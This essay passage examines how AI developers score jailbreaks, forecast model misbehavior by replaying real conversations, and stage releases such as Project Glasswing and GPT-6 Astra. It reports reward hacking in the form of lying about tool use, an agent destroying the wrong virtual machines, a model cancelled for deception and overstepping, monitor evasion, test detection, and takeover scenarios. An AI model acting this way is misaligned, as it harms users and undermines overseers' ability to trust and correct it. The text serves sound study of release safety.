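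Software security has dealt with similar problems for two decades. Its standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a flaw is, while a separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from both. A similar split might work well for jailbreaks, with one rating for what an attacker gains and another for how soon someone is likely to use the jailbreak, given the number of users and the price of access.

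By November 2026 the idea had spread beyond Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS. It covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. A common scale would let governments compare reports from different companies, but the companies would still have to let someone check their scores.

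### Whether repairs last

Anthropic promised to start putting temporary protections in place against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also said it was forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its program for Fable 5 jailbreaks opened on HackerOne at about the same time. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the program by early December 2026, so outsiders don't know how many reports it has received, how it rated them or how long the repairs took.

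A security researcher's complaint that month suggests why those figures would be useful. He and his colleagues had found seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr, which relays his account from IEEE Spectrum, he reported them to Anthropic and the company marked them "resolved". Months later he tried one again with exactly the same prompts, and it still worked.

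If he is right, Anthropic may have repaired one model and not another, a later update may have undone the repair, or someone may have closed the report without fixing anything. Anthropic could detect any of these problems by rerunning the original prompts after every update, as OpenAI did with old jailbreaks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. An independent organization that kept the prompts could run the same check on every affected model and publish how long each jailbreak kept working.

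## Predicting problems before release by replaying real conversations

OpenAI now reruns ordinary conversations, as well as old jailbreaks, to estimate before release how a new model will behave in public use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a test of it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, used between August 2025 and March 2026.

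### How the simulation works

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known misbehavior appears. That share is the forecast for public use.
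5. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of problems. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. An AI grader labeled each answer, and for the dishonesty categories it also read the model's private reasoning, which can help distinguish a lie from a mistake.

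Since the prompts come from real users, nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble. The model also has fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labeled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

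### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine categories of harmful content over three model launches. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

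Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category. Those prompts never produced extremist content from any of the models, so they couldn't predict a change in it. Without that category, replayed conversations score nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven, so the advantage of replaying is much smaller.

Across all 20 categories and three launches, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation overstates the accuracy of the forecasts because some misbehaviors are over 100 times as common as others, so a forecast can score well just by getting the common and rare ones roughly in order. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

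The researchers' main test for GPT-5.4 also compared the simulation with those old rates. If *K* of *N* real answers show a misbehavior and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast gets a penalty of

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

The penalty is lowest when *p* equals the real rate, *K*/*N*. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation had a lower penalty than assuming that nothing would change, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

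| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

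Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. Among the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has only the forecasts and doesn't yet know which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. A predicted fall is therefore a weak reason to worry less about a category, though a predicted jump is a good reason to investigate.

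The GPT-5.4 test was also only partly a forecast. The team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release, which did not clearly beat either alternative. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected mistakes in its comparisons that had favored the simulation, which left the simulation with a narrow advantage over the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.047) and none over the old rates.

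### Calculator hacking

The worst miss in the table concerns a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then act as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Misleading someone about how a sum was done does little harm, but people who rely on a model need to know what it actually did.

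Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding something new. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's launch, the automated audit found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only significant new misbehavior that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period. Since this is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common, it is little evidence of whether the audit would catch a rarer or subtler one.

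OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has some evidence on that question from a related system that monitors coding agents inside the company. Researchers removed the description of each known misbehavior from the monitor's instructions to see if it would still notice the misbehavior. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately bad, but rated fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mostly read the cases rated serious, so they could have missed many of the serious cases.

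For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Instead it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because users' requests were the same in both cases, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

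Tools are part of the problem, because a web search may return different results a month later and a file the user was working on may have changed. Calculator hacking happens only when the model calls the browser, so a small difference in the set-up could suppress it. But Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a software mismatch, which they say they have since fixed. They had generated the answers with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT.

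OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same check on a newer version of the simulation. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehavior. This is encouraging evidence about the simulation, but it doesn't test a forecast. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, then changed the simulation so much that it said it couldn't fairly check them. Skipping that check for a whole model is a real loss, because comparing forecasts with results after release is how the method's accuracy is tested.

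### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of real tool responses, and read-only access to online services. A judge then tried to tell the real continuation of each task from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model had none of these materials and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

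These simulations have since informed two releases. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it found a similar increase when it monitored its employees' use of the model. In one case, a user had allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

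For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and found 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 9.6% of the replays, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this possibility. If newer models get better at noticing simulations, the method will lose one of its main advantages. The results are also based on use by OpenAI's staff, who use agents differently from the public.

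### What old conversations leave out

Deployment simulation reduces what a developer has to learn from the public, but it depends on an earlier mass release. OpenAI can replay hundreds of thousands of conversations because so many people already use ChatGPT. A new company has no such records, and even OpenAI would have few for a completely new kind of product.

The ChatGPT records also leave out many of the people most likely to find something unexpected. Williams and colleagues excluded API and Codex traffic, business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions would remove most subscribers who automate thousands of attempts.

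A larger gap is that the users in these records were talking to the old model. People ask for what they think a model can do, and change their requests once they learn it can do more. Before o3, few people would have asked ChatGPT to find the exact beach in a holiday photo, so replaying their conversations probably wouldn't have revealed how well o3 could do it. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that changes in users' requests cause modest prediction errors when the old and new models are similar. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when the new model is much more capable.

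The replay also stops before the user can respond, and users' responses can reveal mistakes. In one example from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the macro and complained. Sheahan also found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Developers can use that signal only after people have the new model.

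The simulation also can't predict most misuse by determined people. It counts harmful answers to ordinary traffic, which includes some requests from people with bad intentions, but replayed messages can't adapt to the new model's refusals as an attacker's would. A forecast of 16 harmful answers per 100,000 is therefore of little use for estimating how long one persistent person would need to get help with a weapon.

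The method can miss rare failures even when nobody is attacking the model. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages, and calls it a complement to red-teaming. Forecasting methods such as the Gumbel-tail method try to estimate how often rarer failures will happen. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the skewed sample.

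A developer could replay the same records to look for new abilities as well as misbehavior. Old conversations contain many requests that the previous model failed to fulfill. If the new model succeeds at some of them, the developer learns what has become possible and can ask whether any of it is dangerous. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a model in use, but its published tests cover only misbehavior. Replaying old conversations would still miss requests that nobody had thought to make.

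### What outsiders can do with public chats

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest but useful, given the age of the conversations.

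Replaying old chats can even bring out new habits in a model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it did with real users. In general, though, the forecasts were much worse for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the grader made the forecasts somewhat worse, especially for answers that concealed the model's uncertainty.

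Public data lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They aren't sure why, but suggest that both rankings may largely reflect how well the models handle ordinary requests. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

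An outside group can do all this once it has access to a model, though before release only the developer can grant that access. Recent conversations, especially with agents, are harder to get than access. WildChat collected its conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their chats published. Someone could subsidize use of a current agent on the same terms, which would produce evidence that every evaluator could use.

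## Staged release compared with immediate broad release

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that earlier models lacked. Somebody has to use the new model first, and the developer can decide who. An immediate broad release gives everyone access at about the same time, while a staged release starts with a small or trusted group.

### What a developer can hold back

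Developers can stage a model's size, features and limits as well as its list of users. If they have trained several sizes of a model, they can publish the smallest first. They can offer a chat window before tools, since a model that only writes text has fewer ways to cause damage than one that runs commands. They can delay fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples and can weaken its refusals. They can also start with low usage limits or very cautious safeguards and relax them as they learn more.

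Some of these limits are easy to get around. A customer with API access can connect the model to any harness, as OpenClaw's users did, so holding back the company's own agent software achieves little unless the company holds back the API too.

A release can also be staged by price. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, API customers paying by the token got full access immediately. Subscribers were to have it within their flat fee for two weeks, then buy credits from June 23 until Anthropic had enough computing power to restore it to the plans. Anthropic planned this because of limited capacity, but it would have ended the cheapest experimentation while people were still learning what the model could do. The government's recall took Fable 5 offline after three days, before the change took effect.

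### GPT-2 in 2019

The term "staged release" became common in 2019, when OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

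Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no direct evidence that anyone had carried it out. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.9 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

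OpenAI could not withdraw a version once its weights were public, so each stage had to provide evidence about the next. Staging by size was reasonable because the larger versions did much the same things somewhat better. It would work less well for an ability that appears only in the largest version.

The delay's usefulness also depended on nobody else building the model. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its version for more than two months after that, which can't have protected anyone very much.

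### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to members of a new program, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to use it before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the decision on the day of the announcement.

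Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so subsidized access doesn't have to be public. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, PitchBook's typical agent attempt costs $3, so the full $100 million would cover about 33 million attempts.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that most had found hundreds each. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

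Repairs did not keep up with discovery. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. By then Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

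Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the final average is likely to be longer. Adding partners would have produced more reports for the same overworked maintainers.

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. On June 2 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations for the restricted program, all of which had to meet security requirements. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the first model of the same class with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from admitting only a handful of organizations to releasing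 a public version in less than three months.

The partners had a nine-week head start, counting from April 7. The software industry usually waits 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing it, so that people can install a fix. Nine weeks was too short for even the first flaws to complete that process. Whether that mattered depends on how well the public version's safeguards kept attackers from using the same abilities.

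### One model with two sets of safeguards

The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the security safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers send security requests, attempts to copy the model, and most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in its early data.

Splitting the model this way lets the public explore nearly everything it can do, while experts explore the dangerous areas. Access also varies by subject. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the security safeguards still in place.

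Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards would hold, because an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used one widely.

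That plan requires Anthropic to see what users do, so the company began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. This removes the zero-retention option that the virus-research platform had used to hide its content, but it also reduces privacy for every other business customer.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again announced one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs. Eight months after Glasswing began, Anthropic has admitted more organizations but still has not publicly released a version without the safeguards. Restricted access to such a version looks more like a permanent arrangement than a stage before broad release.

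### OpenAI's releases of Astra

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra similarly but much faster. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen its protections. On September 3, it began the broad release with strict safeguards, but only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the advanced security abilities. Members of a program called Daybreak Blue would get them next.

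A tier's label can be a poor guide to what the tier allows. In August, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier gave approved defenders the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security safeguards, and its Daybreak Red tier gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5% for the public version of Sol and 2% for the Daybreak Blue version. Removing Sol's system-level safeguards made almost no difference on those requests, probably because the model itself still refused them.

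OpenAI also has a commercial reason to offer such tiers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considers defensive security sales a critical source of revenue. A company that sells restricted access has an interest in describing its model as too powerful for everyone else, though the restrictions may still serve a purpose.

On September 28 OpenAI went further and confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI cancelled the release because of how the model behaved. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had seen high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond its task without checking with the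 user.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on its predecessor in some areas, but not enough in staying within limits and reporting on its own work. By November the public was using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

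Limiting release to a trusted group would not have solved this problem. Screening users helps when the danger comes from their intentions, but a model that oversteps and then misreports what it did can harm careful users too. The case also shows that a developer can sometimes find a serious problem without the public's help.

Outsiders learned little about how OpenAI decided to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car with unreliable brakes, but said the published information didn't show how likely this model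 was to cause harm.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause, still in force in early December, covers only new models, so it did not remove anyone's access to Fable 5.2.

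Johnson's article treats the pause in releases and a separate delay in training as one decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would also wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. Pausing releases affects only what customers can use, whereas delaying training holds back the company as well. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it planned to wait two weeks before using new models to help build their successors.

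### What staging can gain

A small first group of users is much easier to monitor. Anthropic could talk to each of its 50 Glasswing partners, whereas ChatGPT has roughly 850 million free users. Knowing which company sent an odd request also helps an investigator interpret it, and the investigator can call the company to ask about it.

Outsiders can still get access to a model released only to trusted organizations. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 39% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion. The 1% is made up, but the calculation shows why Anthropic made security a condition of joining.

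Staging also gives defenders time and lets the developer reverse a release. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2. But people keep whatever they made with a model before it was shut off, including working attacks.

How much safer the later broad release becomes depends on what the first group can find. Take the made-up flaw from the earlier illustration, in the version with ten times the users, where misusers find it 1.5 times on average before the developer repairs it. Now let a trusted group test the model for *T* days first, and suppose the group would need *t* days on average to find the flaw. If it searches at a steady rate, it misses the flaw with probability e^(−*T*/*t*). If the developer also repairs everything the group finds before the broad release, the expected number of misuse finds falls to

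1.5 × e^(−*T*/*t*)

The table uses the nine weeks between the start of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5.

| Average time the group needs | Chance it misses the flaw in 63 days | Expected misuse finds after broad release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.2% | 0.003 |
| 30 days | 12% | 0.18 |
| 100 days | 53% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 days | 94% | 1.41 |

Nine weeks of testing eliminates nearly all the flaws that this group is good at finding, but few of those it isn't looking for. Doubling the stage to 18 weeks would reduce the last figure only from 1.41 to 1.32. Bringing in people with different interests would reduce it much more, if some of them could find such a flaw in a month.

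### The case against delaying release

The most developed argument against staged release is *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026. It mainly recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model, because otherwise the gap between what they use internally and what the public can use grows. Its main example is Mythos. According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version internally on February 24, six weeks before Glasswing and 15 weeks before Fable 5.

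The essay is mostly about the risk that an AI system, or a few people controlling one, will take over. Suppose a company uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model builds a stronger successor. The successor's goals depend largely on the model that built it. If those goals are bad, checking the successor just before public release is too late, because the company already has it running internally. By then the successor might be able to fake good behavior, escape, or influence the decision about its own release. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model.

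The essayist argues that delay also has drawbacks. The public and most policymakers can't understand or respond to abilities they have never seen. Outside safety researchers have to study older models, and fewer defenders can use the best tools. The company and its chosen partners hold more of the power. If the public version catches up all at once, society faces one large jump instead of several small ones. The essayist points to AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which the public uses models months behind those inside the leading company, and so does little to stop a disaster.

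Rules that apply only at release could widen the gap. The essay cites SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before deploying a frontier model publicly. If the assessment delays the release but not the company's own use, outsiders fall further behind.

The essayist concedes that delaying broad release probably reduces misuse in the near term, for the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophe. The essay treats the effect over one to five years as unclear and longer delay as probably harmful, because early public use helps society learn about the risks and brings in more defenders. The balance also differs by subject, since biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse biological requests with less harm to defenders.

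The largest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up AI research everywhere. Rival developers can use the model for their own research or train on its answers, which narrows the leader's margin and brings more powerful systems sooner. The essayist guesses that the benefits outweigh this drawback and notes that companies can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. The essayist also grants that delaying public release could be a first step toward slowing AI development, but asks people with that aim to be open about it.

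### How well the argument applies to 2026

Both readers who commented on the essay pointed to what happens inside companies. One concluded that companies should delay development and internal use, which the essay's subtitle allows for. The other guessed that a takeover by an internal model was a much greater risk than one by a public model. Neither reader argued for releasing sooner, and someone could agree with both and still favor staged release.

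The essay is less convincing about Mythos itself. The essayist thinks Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But Anthropic was also worried about lesser harms, such as cheap attacks on software with unpatched flaws. In May, 86% of the serious flaws it had reported in open-source software still had no known patch. A public release without safeguards in February would have let attackers search for the same flaws before the maintainers had heard of any of them.

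Releasing a version with safeguards to the public answers part of the objection. From July onward, anyone could use a Mythos-class model for most purposes, with the main restrictions in security and biology. The public could learn how such a model affects programming or office work, and outside researchers could study its behavior. People working in the restricted fields still have to take the company's word for what the version without safeguards can do.

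Amodei's November measures also address the essay's main condition, since they delay training and some internal use as well as public release, but the delays are short. For a model that could automate AI research, the essayist would go much further and release it to the public before the company used it for that research. Anthropic's two-week experiment moves in the same direction but only slightly narrows the gap between internal use and public release. Jain described the opposite approach at OpenAI, saying that development should be safe inside the company too, but that models shipped to users face "an extremely high bar".

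Anthropic has also let METR and other outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so outsiders can learn about an internal model without a public release. The essayist guesses that limited external access misses most of the benefits of a public release. That seems right for broad awareness and for discovering unexpected uses, but much less so for finding dangerous abilities, where a few skilled people with full access may learn more than the public could.

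### What experts can find that a crowd can't

The best recent example of such testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

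Eight months later the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models compromised a hardened company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, never succeeded. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

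The test measured what the models can do with OpenAI's safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. An attacker using the public version would face refusals, monitoring and perhaps an alert security team. The result therefore shows how much depends on the safeguards, but it is not an estimate of how often attackers will succeed.

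Cheap mass access could hardly have produced this evidence, because the public lacks a version of the model without safeguards and a realistic network that it may legally attack. When the model refuses a request, the user doesn't find out whether it could have done the task. The computing itself was cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than one month of a $200 subscription.

Experts can also repeat the same test on successive models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so tasks that people consider harder are not always harder for a model. Users' stories are difficult to compare in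 this way because each user tries something different.

Private data give experts another advantage. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and checked the answers against unpublished results from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models, which had no training for the task, did better than specialized protein models. Because the results were never public, the models couldn't have memorized them, and outsiders couldn't have run the check.

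Such tests are less useful to the public when the results come out after the model's release. The institute's report on Zero Energy came out on December 1, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating OpenAI had reached from its own tests before launch.

### What a crowd can find that experts can't

Trusted testers mostly find what the developer chose them to find. The Glasswing partners, who maintain software, found software flaws. With 33 million subsidized attempts, they could try the model as many times as a fairly large crowd, but most of those attempts would be variations on one request, to look for mistakes in code. GPT-3's users learned to make it reason in steps by playing a text adventure, which nobody in such a program has a reason to do.

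A large enough group of testers with varied interests can discover more of what a broad release would reveal. Early testers of GPT-4's image reading, for example, asked it where photographs had been taken, but a thousand people can't try everything that hundreds of millions will.

Some problems appear only at scale. Baronchelli says that developers can't always predict how AI agents will behave together by testing them one at a time, because the size of the group can change the outcome. They can simulate a group of agents, but they can't easily reproduce thousands of agents with different owners, instructions and tools working on the same websites. Moltbook gave an early but confused picture of that situation, after its agents were already public.

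The public is also good at finding where safeguards such as Fable 5's are too strict. A security team can report that the classifier blocks its audits, but ordinary users have to discover which school chemistry questions or medical worries trigger it. A small trial would find the most common false alarms and miss many of the rest, for the same reason that small tests miss rare behavior.

### Four kinds of access compared

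Free, paid, identity-checked and trusted access differ in more than the number of people they admit.

| Access | Who gets in | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Almost anyone | Requests and answers, but little about the person | An account, which the user can easily replace |
| Paid | Anyone with a working means of payment | The same, plus payment details that can link accounts | An account and its remaining allowance |
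| Identity-checked | People or organizations that apply and pass a check | The same, plus a name and stated purpose to compare with the requests | Permission tied to the person or organization |
| Trusted | A few organizations that the developer selects | The same, plus reports and direct contact | Access for one partner or the whole program |

Charging for access adds little security, since attackers can use stolen keys and resold accounts. Higher prices mostly exclude honest people with little money, so they are a poor way to screen for intent.

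An identity check lets the developer apply a ban to a person's new accounts, which a payment requirement can't do. It also lets the developer judge whether a request fits the applicant's work. A hospital might reasonably want help with a vaccine, but it would be suspicious if it asked how to break into a power company. The check can still fail if the evidence of identity is poor or if a real company has a dishonest employee.

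Observing a model more closely doesn't guarantee understanding it better. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra in every external use that involves tools, but it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. Knowing who the customer is also doesn't help when the model takes an unauthorized action that the customer didn't request.

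For downloadable weights, even an identity check achieves little, because the first person to share a copy would make it useless.

A company could combine the tiers by giving everyone a guarded version and letting people apply for more access in particular subjects, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. But verification programs favor people with an employer and a recognized profession. Some of the most surprising discoveries have come from people with neither, such as Liam Price, who would have been an unlikely choice for a trusted group of mathematicians.
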